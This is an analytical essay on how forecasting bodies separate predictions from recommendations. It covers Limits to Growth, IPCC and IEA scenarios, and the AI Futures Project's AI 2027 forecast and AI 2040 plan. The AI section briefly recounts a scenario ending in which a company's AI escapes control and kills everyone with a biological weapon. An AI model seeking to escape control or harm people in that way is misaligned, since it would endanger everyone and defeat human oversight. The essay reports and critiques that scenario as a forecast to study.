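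Oldenburg and Papyshev's warning about hidden options is reasonable, but "this will happen unless you act" is a conditional forecast, not a claim of inevitability. MIRI wants governments to be able to switch off AI development, which would make no sense if it thought nobody could stop AI development. A better objection is that each camp may be wrong to think that only its own remedy would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a study that fits their argument more closely. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable.

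People have already delayed releasing some AI systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model maliciously. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. This shows that a developer can hold back a finished model for some months, but because OpenAI had already built GPT-2, the delay is little evidence about whether anyone could stop AI development for years.

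Local opposition has also blocked some of the data centres that AI depends on. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted against Project Blue, a plan for a huge data centre complex, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. A company that loses a vote in one town can usually build in another, so these votes probably move more data centres than they prevent. Similar limits would have much more effect if states or Congress adopted them. Complaints about sonic booms, for example, led to a national ban on supersonic flight over land.

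## How do climate and energy bodies keep forecasts and recommendations apart?

Governments often rely on official studies of future energy use and climate when deciding whether to allow a data centre, a coal mine or a new runway. The organisations behind these studies have spent decades trying to describe possible futures without appearing to predict or recommend them. Many of their difficulties had already come up in a 1972 book.

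### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented World3, a computer model of the world. They built it at MIT for the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists. World3 simulated population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100, using about a hundred causal links. In the model, population and industrial capital grow exponentially because more people have more children and more factories make it possible to build more factories. Hunger, pollution and the rising cost of mining hold back this growth, but only after delays.

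In the team's "standard run", human values and the economy continue to work as they had since 1900. Industry grows until mining takes so much investment that too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then collapses, followed by food supplies and medical care, and the population falls during the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the assumed resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

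The arithmetic of exponential growth explains why doubling the resources made so little difference. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it will last:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r

The team assumed a 250-year supply at 1970 rates of use. If use grew by 4 per cent a year, that supply would last only 60 years, and a 500-year supply only 76. Economists objected that use would not keep growing at this rate, because scarcity raises prices, so people use less and look for substitutes.

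The MIT team described their graphs as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will rise and then fall, without knowing how high. They left the scales off the vertical axes and wrote that the exact timing of events was not meaningful. They said they were looking for "behavior modes", such as steady growth or collapse. In the terms used here, the runs were projections. But the comparison with a ball makes the model sound more reliable than it was. People know a ball will fall because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody had seen a world economy reach its limits.

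Readers had some reason to take the runs as predictions, because the team also wrote that if trends continued, a sudden decline was "the most probable result", and that without major change growth "will certainly stop within the next century". Both forecasts are conditional, but the condition is easy to forget, and the second is stated with certainty. Some critics also got the date wrong, claiming that the book had predicted collapse by 2000, although every run showed the economy still growing in that year.

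The *Limits to Growth* team were unusually open about how they moved from projecting to recommending. They wrote that in ranking one model run above another, "we, the experimenters, are inserting our own values". They wanted a world that would not suddenly collapse and that met everyone's basic material needs, and they looked for policies that would produce one in the model. In one successful run, births equalled deaths from 1975, industrial capital stopped growing in 1990, and each unit of output used a quarter as many resources as in 1970. Average income settled at three times the world average at the time of writing.

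This comparison favours the steady state because the team set political feasibility aside when designing it, then compared it with a world in which nobody changes course. They called the steady-state run an illustration and admitted that the model couldn't show how to reach that state. Yet they concluded that the general direction for action was "obvious", and the Club of Rome's executive committee added that significant change had to come within the decade.

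### Fifty years of comparisons

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared three runs from *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best. The run that relied on new technology far overestimated food and industrial output per person, and the run with a stabilised world underestimated population. Sustainability Matters' *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future* (2008) reported the result as showing that the book's "forecasts" of collapse were "on-track".

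But Turner could test only the growth that comes before the collapse. The amount of resources left, which determines when the standard run collapses, was also especially hard to measure. Turner's estimates for 2000 ranged from 76 to 91 per cent of the original stock, too wide to rule out any of the three runs. Turner acknowledged that the comparison was not "absolute confirmation" of the model.

How much a good fit should change anyone's mind depends on how well rival models fit the same data:

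odds after = odds before × P(data | collapse model) / P(data | rival model)

Suppose someone gives the collapse model a 20 per cent chance of being right, and the only rival is a model in which growth continues. If the observed data had a probability of 0.8 under the collapse model and 0.7 under the rival, that person's confidence in collapse should rise to only about 22 per cent. Thirty years of data that fit the collapse model would make little difference, because both models predicted growth over that period.

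Turner argued that the fit deserves more weight because the parts of World3 affect one another, so a serious mistake in one would probably cause errors in the others. The fit is therefore some evidence that the model links population, food and industry correctly while they are growing, but much weaker evidence about what people will do when resources run short.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the exercise with a later version of the model and got a different ranking. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), a summary of the study, Herrington reported that the data were close to all four scenarios tested. They were closest to one with twice the resources, which ends in collapse from pollution, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a moderate decline. Several variables in the four scenarios diverge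 significantly only after 2020, so Herrington could not tell from the data which of the two the world was following. Herrington still expected economic growth to halt within two decades, because it does in both scenarios. This forecast may be right, but it relies on the part of the model that nobody had yet been able to test.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's settings to fit eight series of data. The adjusted model had 18 per cent less overall error and showed a collapse "between 2024 and 2030". But some of the new settings are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent. The model also fit the food and human welfare data less well than before.

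Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the links in the model hold only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because people would reorganise the economy in a collapse. If so, a better fit to the rising edge gives little support to the collapse that follows. The dates would make the model easy to score as a forecast, but if the economy is still growing in 2031, its defenders can point to the warning about timing.

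### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. The IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. Under its principles, its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may need to deal objectively with matters that affect particular policies.

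The IPCC's scientists mostly follow this rule by making conditional forecasts. In 2018 they reported that in scenarios that keep global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The IPCC did not choose the 1.5°C target, because governments had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Newspapers and campaigners turned the finding into a warning that people had twelve years to save the planet. That deadline depends on the target, so someone willing to accept 2°C of warming could reject it while agreeing with all the figures.

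The rule also keeps the IPCC from deciding how much warming is too much. In a 1992 treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The IPCC wrote in its 2001 assessment that deciding what counts as dangerous is a value judgement. Scientists can estimate how many coral reefs will die at 2°C of warming, but their estimates can't settle how much a reef is worth compared with cheaper electricity.

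The IPCC can reasonably claim that it doesn't tell governments what to do, but its reports are unlikely to leave every policy equally easy to defend. The choice of which scenarios to study can favour some policies, and so can plain facts. In 2014, government delegates, who approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, removed charts showing emissions from countries grouped by income. The charts might have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions most.

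### Should emission scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published forty scenarios of future emissions, all without new climate policies, and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its 2001 assessment used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. A government would plan very differently for the low end of that range than for the high end.

The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely the outcomes are. If experts did not provide probabilities, he argued, people who knew less would supply their own. Suppose, for example, that the chance of more than 3°C of warming is 80 per cent in a high-emission scenario and 10 per cent in a low one. Someone who considers the two scenarios equally likely will put the overall chance at 45 per cent, while someone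 who gives the high-emission scenario a 10 per cent chance will put it at 17 per cent.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, while the twenty-first century will happen only once and depends on human choices. They thought probabilities from experts would make the future look better understood than it is.

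Later that year, as Schneider had feared, two climate scientists, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Giving the scenarios equal weight is itself a judgement about the future, and it makes the result depend on how many high scenarios the IPCC happened to write.

Grübler and Nakićenović were right that a single probability can hide the effect of a choice, so a government deciding whether to tax carbon needs conditional forecasts. But an engineer designing a harbour wall can't choose the world's emissions and has to build for some sea level. A probability doesn't require repeated trials, since forecasters routinely give probabilities for individual elections. The IPCC eventually gave likely ranges of warming within each scenario but still no probabilities for the scenarios themselves.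 The government can work with those ranges, but the engineer also needs to know how likely each scenario is.

### How the highest scenario became "business as usual"

By 2011 researchers had replaced these scenarios with four new ones, named after the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other human influences would cause in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumes a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. The energy researchers who built it placed it higher than about nine in ten no-policy scenarios.

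Many climate scientists, journalists and officials nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Since it assumed no climate policy, people could easily take it for what would happen if governments did nothing. It was also useful for research, because strong warming makes the effects on crops or rainfall easier to distinguish from natural variation. But a study comparing RCP8.5 with a low scenario could seem to show the benefits of climate policy, even though much of the difference came from assumptions about population and coal.

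In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario, had become increasingly implausible. It would require people to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, but coal use had barely grown for several years. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, well below the 4–5°C in RCP8.5. They asked researchers to keep RCP8.5 as an extreme case but stop presenting it as the likely one.

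Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the scenario. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the scenario. The match is also weak evidence, as Turner's was, because the four scenarios had barely separated by 2020 and even the lowest was only about 7 per cent out. A better reply was that thawing permafrost and damaged forests could release more carbon than the models assumed, so concentrations might get very high even if people burned less coal. This is a good reason to study severe warming, but it doesn't make the scenario's coal use more likely.

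It can be sensible to study an unlikely scenario, such as a severe flood, when the damage would be great. The mistake was to use RCP8.5, a stress test, as the baseline. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of emissions that high was low, given recent changes in energy. Schneider had wanted this kind of rough judgement twenty years earlier, but by the time the IPCC made it, thousands of studies had already used the scenario.

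### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes several scenarios side by side in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The Stated Policies Scenario projects the effects of policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, introduced in 2021, works backward from an energy system with net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The IEA says that neither is a forecast.

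The amount of solar capacity that the world installs each year shows how different they are. The 2030 figures below come from the scenarios the agency published in 2023:

| Year | Source of the figure | New solar capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Actual | About 220 |
| 2030 | Stated Policies Scenario | About 500 |
| 2030 | Net Zero Scenario | More than 800 |
| 2024 | Actual | About 550 |

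The world passed the Stated Policies figure for 2030 about a year after the IEA published it. This doesn't mean the world is on course for net zero, which also requires a steep fall in the use of coal, oil and gas. Coal use reached a record in 2024.

This was the latest in a long run of low projections. According to *The Economist* in June 2024, the agency's 2009 outlook projected 244 gigawatts of total solar capacity by 2030, and the world reached that in 2016. In a widely shared chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, the line for actual installations climbs steeply, while each year's projection branches off it and stays nearly flat.

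The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they were never forecasts. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019), IEA analyst Brent Wanner argued that the growth of solar power had depended on government support. Governments can also withdraw support, as China did when it cut its subsidies in 2018. A scenario that holds policies fixed will underestimate solar growth if governments keep strengthening them.

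That explains part of the error, but the scenarios also contained assumptions about costs and factories. If the world installs the same amount of solar capacity every year, manufacturers must stop expanding as soon as the projection begins, which no policy of the time required. Cheap panels can also spread without new government support. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because grid electricity had become expensive. Each year's projection started from a similar model, so the errors are not independent, but analysts who miss in the same direction for more than a decade have good reason to change the model.

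The agency does make forecasts in a separate series of reports on renewable energy. In 2025 it lowered its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by about 5 per cent, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China. Readers can check that forecast against actual growth in 2030, but they can't test a scenario in the same way, even if many investors use it as a forecast, because the agency says it isn't one.

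### The argument over the agency's scenarios

Critics on both sides have accused the IEA of presenting a preference as a prediction. From 2018 the campaign group Oil Change International argued that oil companies were using the agency's main policy scenario to justify new oil fields. In 2021 the agency reported that its net-zero pathway needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Many people read this as an instruction to stop drilling, and Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, called the report a sequel to the film *La La Land*.

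The 2021 statement applied only if oil demand fell as fast as it does in the pathway. If demand stays high, the world will need new fields, because output from existing ones declines. The agency's September 2025 study of that decline is consistent with the 2021 statement, although some commentators called it a reversal. The statement was based on a steep fall in oil use, while the study examined what it would take to maintain supply.

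In July 2025 Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, said that the United States would leave the IEA unless it reformed, and dismissed its projection of a peak in oil demand as nonsense. That November the agency brought back its Current Policies Scenario, which it had dropped in 2020. This scenario counts only policies already in force and assumes that new technologies spread more slowly. It shows oil demand growing to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050, while the Stated Policies Scenario shows it levelling off around 2030. Environmental groups accused the agency of giving in to pressure. In February 2026 Wright repeated the threat to leave and pressed the agency to drop its focus on net zero.

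The argument over the International Energy Agency's scenarios mixed up the factual question of whether oil demand will peak around 2030 with the question of whether governments should aim for net zero. The net-zero scenario has no bearing on when demand will peak, and deleting it would not make the other scenarios more accurate. Someone who opposes the goal may still want to know what it would involve. Bringing back the Current Policies Scenario gives readers another useful projection. Its name suggests that it simply shows what happens if governments do nothing more, but its results also depend on the agency's cautious assumptions about technology, which the solar record gives good reason to doubt.

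### Labels, assumptions and probabilities

Scenario labels helped specialists but often misled everyone else, because "standard run", "business as usual" and "current policies" all sound like the normal course of events. A label such as "no climate policy and five times as much coal" would be clumsy, but a journalist who used it would be telling readers what the scenario assumed.

Publishing the assumptions worked better. Hausfather and Peters could challenge RCP8.5 because its assumptions about coal use were public, and because the MIT team stated their values openly, a reader can accept their model and still reject the steady state. But the assumptions usually stay in the technical report, while the graph appears in newspapers and investors' presentations.

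These bodies most often left out probabilities, which would have done most to keep readers from mistaking an extreme scenario for the likely one. Official bodies can publish them, as the United Nations' population forecasters did in 2024 when they put the chance that the world's population will peak this century at about 80 per cent. Researchers at Resources for the Future, an American institute, have asked experts for probabilities of future emissions, including the chance of new climate policies. Nobody can check the calibration of a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. But the IEA could publish a probability range each year for the solar capacity that the world will install in the following year, and within ten years readers would know how far to trust its ranges.

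## What happened when one team wrote both a forecast and a plan for AI?

The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, tried to avoid the confusion that surrounds official energy scenarios by publishing its forecast and its recommendation separately. The forecast, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". Fifteen months later, much the same team published a plan, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation and not a prediction when they launched it.

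### The forecast

*AI 2027* is the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research during 2027. Each system helps build a better one, a feedback loop known as an *intelligence explosion*. By the end of the year the company has *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, called "race", OpenBrain keeps going and loses control of its AI, which kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, called "slowdown", the company stops to make its AI safer, and a small committee of company and government officials ends up controlling the superintelligence.

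The team wrote the story one period at a time, working out each period from the one before, until they reached an ending. They then threw that draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Their reason for adding it doesn't make either ending less accurate. The lack of a probability for each ending in the main text is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to grade the forecast.

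The title also misled people. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The median falls later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks something could happen soon but could also take decades. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029. Readers who took the title as the date the team expected would have thought the team more confident than it was. The whole story was even less likely than human-level AI arriving in 2027, because it combines so many claims.

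### Grading the forecast

In February 2026 the team checked their predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. In simple cases this amounts to:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time the world took to reach it

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI had reached it by October, after six months, so on this measure the pace was about a third. Other predictions did better:

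| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of repairing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June | $500 billion by October |

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave an overall pace of about 65 per cent. Without the grouping, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. They preferred the 65 per cent figure. Grouping makes sense if several predictions depend on the same thing, because otherwise one good guess about data centres could count many times. In July 2026 they added that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75 per cent.

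Dividing the scenario's timetable by the pace gives a rough new date. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace this takes 49 months, until about May 2029, and at 75 per cent it takes 43 months, until late 2028. (The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push these dates back.)

This is a good result for a forecast with so many specific claims, and the team published every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet. But they graded themselves, and some verdicts depended on what they counted as the prediction. For example, the original forecast's graph of the length of programming tasks AI could complete contained an error. Progress was 66 per cent as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104 per cent as fast as the curve the team said their model should have produced. They reported both figures, but a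 forecaster should normally be judged on the published version.

The grading also covers only the first nine months, when the scenario is least unusual. Many people expected AI to improve and AI companies to grow in 2025. The forecast's distinctive claims are about what happens once AI can do its own research, and the early data provide little evidence for or against them. Turner's test of *The Limits to Growth* had the same weakness, since it covered only the years before the predicted collapse.

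### Changing the date

The team's expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Most of their updates concern the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. These are the median dates:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
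| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on long programming tasks. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive by October 2070.

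A bigger change came on 10 November. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario had not reached until five months later. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

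Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 per cent in even the team's most aggressive model. That is a reason to suspect the model, but the measurement could also be wrong, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The team checked their conclusion with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these relied on the same METR report or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

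These forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The same post called for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one, 2027 could pass without an automated researcher and the forecast would not have been wrong.

### The plan

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI companies have to publish their research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. AI continues to improve until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Governments then hold it at that level while researchers work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The plan relies on inspections of data centres to catch cheating, and on each country's ability to disable the other's computers if it finds any.

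The team divided the story into a recommendation and a prediction. It recommends that governments carry out the plan and predicts what would happen if they did. This is the same as the division between a design and the conditional forecast inside it. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, described a slightly different rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his version, America makes only good choices because the team decided that it would, but every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to cheat.

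The two rules disagree about China. Signing the deal is part of carrying out the plan, so by the authors' rule China's signature is a recommendation. By Alexander's, it is a forecast of what China would do if America asked. Sorting the main events shows where a reader could get lost:

| Event in the story | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| America offers China a deal in 2029 | Recommendation | A better alternative, or evidence that the deal would do harm |
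| China accepts | Conditional forecast, on Alexander's rule | A serious offer that China refuses |
| Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal | Conditional forecast | No deal, and no superintelligence for years afterwards |
| The economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33 | Conditional forecast | Much slower growth under the deal |
| Every American receives a share of the new wealth | Recommendation | An objection to the policy, or too little wealth to share |
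| People hand some government powers to AI in about 2040 | Unclear | It depends which kind of claim it is |

The team did not expect governments to follow the plan. Kokotajlo said in an interview that they put the chance of governments adopting Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thought that even then there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Multiplying the figures gives a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe. These low odds are not a decisive objection to the plan, because much of the doubt is about whether governments will try it. It could still be better than every alternative, as its authors claim it is.

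### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote the plan as a story because they think writing one is a good way to test a policy. In this test, which they call *scenario scrutiny*, someone who proposes a policy has to write a detailed and plausible account of a world in which it makes things better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists the faults that writing a scenario can expose in a policy proposal. Some proposals have no content beyond an appealing value, such as "democratic" AI. Others depend on a bad analogy. For example, a government might plan to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done before, but the scenario's writer has to explain what happens when AI can do the new jobs too. Someone writing a scenario in which America beats China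 to human-level AI has to explain what America would do with its lead.

The test changed the team's plan. They wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI could do all of a company's programming, but realised that the two countries could not verify a robust agreement without monitoring technology, much of which did not exist. So, earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it. Through this backcasting, the team found a step that an abstract treaty proposal could easily have left out.

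Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a policy than failing it. The team compare the test to requiring a building firm to submit a blueprint and cost estimates with its bid. A firm that can't produce them should not get the contract, but one that can may still be the wrong choice. Suppose 20 per cent of policies are good. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the good policies would pass the test, and that half of the bad ones would too because they are well written. A policy that passes then has about a 31 per cent chance of being good, up from 20 per cent, while one that fails has about a 5 per cent chance.

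A bad policy can succeed in a scenario because the author chooses the world in which to test it. The team acknowledge this danger, along with the risk that writing a scenario makes its author overconfident. They suggest checking a policy against many scenarios, and this would help even more if the policy's opponents wrote some of them. In the suggestions for further work in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asked for a large set of competing scenarios, "some predictive, and some prescriptive". Until other people write them, readers can't compare *Plan A* with its rivals in equal detail.

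### Which parts do the authors want?

Richard Ngo, who had criticised the plan's treatment of a race with China, also objected to its form. He called it an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that many readers, like him, struggled to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism.

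Ngo's main example was the handover to AI in 2040. The team might think 2040 is the ideal date, the best date that politics would allow, or just one that would easily win support. Ngo wanted a much slower handover, and according to Mowshowitz so did the team. But the date is in the title, so people who hear only one sentence about the plan may think the team recommends handing power to AI by 2040. Ngo worried that opponents could then use the plan to claim that even people who fear AI want rapid progress. He advised the team to remove every date after the agreement.

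Mowshowitz replied that a story has to follow one path, and that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. The team conceded more in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, written to another critic, where they said they wished they had separated the descriptive from the normative better. They had written a supplement on their assumptions partly to do this, but they thought the difficulty was inherent to the format.

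The ambiguity is only partly inherent in telling a story. A novelist can't interrupt every scene to give a probability, but a website can print a label in the margin, such as "we recommend this", "we expect this if governments follow the plan", or "we chose this to keep the story moving". The third label would suit the intelligence explosion, which follows soon after the handover. Alexander explained in a separate blog post that this timing was only for narrative flow, and that if the AI systems of 2040 needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long. A sixty-year difference is important enough to be labeled in the scenario itself.

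### What if the deal breaks down?

The second criticism is that the plan may not be safe. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson pointed out that the deal holds back AI software while companies keep building computers. If the deal collapsed, anyone who restarted the race would have far more computing power than in 2030. Davidson compared this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

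By his reading of the plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The team estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If C is the growth in computing power, then:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

A hundredfold increase would make an intelligence explosion 5², or 25, times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase would make it 5⁴, or 625, times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

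The last figure is hard to believe, because some research takes time no matter how many computers are available. If a tenth of the year were spent waiting for experiments that more computing could not speed up, the explosion would still take more than a month, though a month would also be dangerously short.

The team knew about this problem, and their answer was that each country could threaten to disable the other's computers. Davidson doubted that a country would carry out the threat. If China caught America cheating and destroyed its data centres, America would destroy China's in return, doing enormous damage to both economies. China might prefer to join the race. He suggested limiting the construction of computers instead and letting software improve slowly. He wasn't sure this would be safer, but he thought governments should try it first because it would be easier to reverse, since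 they could build more data centres later but nobody would want to demolish existing ones.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Let n be the risk of catastrophe without one, k the risk if a deal lasts, and b the risk if it breaks down. A deal reduces the risk only if the chance that it lasts is greater than:

(b − n) / (b − k)

Someone who puts the three risks at 10, 5 and 40 per cent should want a deal only if it has at least an 86 per cent chance of lasting, while someone who puts them at 70, 15 and 80 per cent should want one if that chance is at least 15 per cent. Two people could therefore fully agree with Davidson's argument about broken deals and still disagree about the plan. Davidson remained sympathetic to the plan.

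### Are the economics plausible?

In *Superintelligence soon*, the economic writer James Pethokoukis (2026) criticized the conditional forecasts. He argued that the economic case was weak even if readers accepted the claims about the technology, and that this cast doubt on the recommendations that rested on that case. He proposed a rule that if one key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd.

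Many economists would agree with him about growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, considered growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent much more reasonable. One reason for caution is that an economy depends on whatever machines still can't do. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a paper on AI and growth, compares these tasks to the weak links in a chain. In a very simple version, suppose machines do a share s of all work instantly and at no cost, and people move to the rest. Output can then grow at most to:

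1 / (1 − s) times its old level

If machines took over half of all work, output could double. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 7 per cent a year. To grow by 85 per cent in a single year, an economy would have to automate about 46 per cent of its remaining work. The team thinks this speed is possible because AI systems could design and run robots, which would build more robots. Jones also thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI removes nearly all the weak links, but expects this to take decades.

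The team answered similar objections from Krier by pointing to their detailed economic supplement, and complained that he had not engaged with it. Mowshowitz thought the team's projections were too optimistic but argued that the plan would hold up even if the economic effects were much smaller.

Mowshowitz is mostly right, and Pethokoukis's rule is too strict. The argument for a deal rests on the danger of superintelligence, not on the growth rate in 2033. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and still expect modest growth, so slow growth wouldn't rule out that danger. It would hurt other parts of the plan, though. Alexander describes a dividend for every American that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Without that money, governments would find it harder to support people who lose their jobs or to persuade other countries to accept the restrictions.

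The team's success with *AI 2027* is little help in judging its plan. Most of the forecasts the team has checked concern AI's abilities and the AI industry, while the plan depends on forecasts about treaties, voters and whole economies. People who forecast a technology well have often misjudged its effects. The team's record has still brought it attention, and according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

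### When the forecast overtook the plan

By November the team's own forecast had created a more immediate problem for the plan. The plan has America and China making their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, but that may be too late if AI can replace a company's researchers in 2027. Lifland and colleagues therefore recommended an immediate industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo had already said in July that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

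The team kept the plan's values and its basic idea of slowing down and checking that everyone complied, but the new forecast changed the deadlines and the order of the steps. People who share the team's fears but expect AI to take until 2045 could keep the original order and set later dates.

### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay with nearly the opposite view. They wrote that the title was a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" did not mean unimportant.

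Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can happen quickly, but the other two depend on habits, laws and organisations. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades. They also expected people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

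The essay's recommendations centre on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argued that if AI is normal, such restrictions would create the concentrated power and single points of failure that people should fear.

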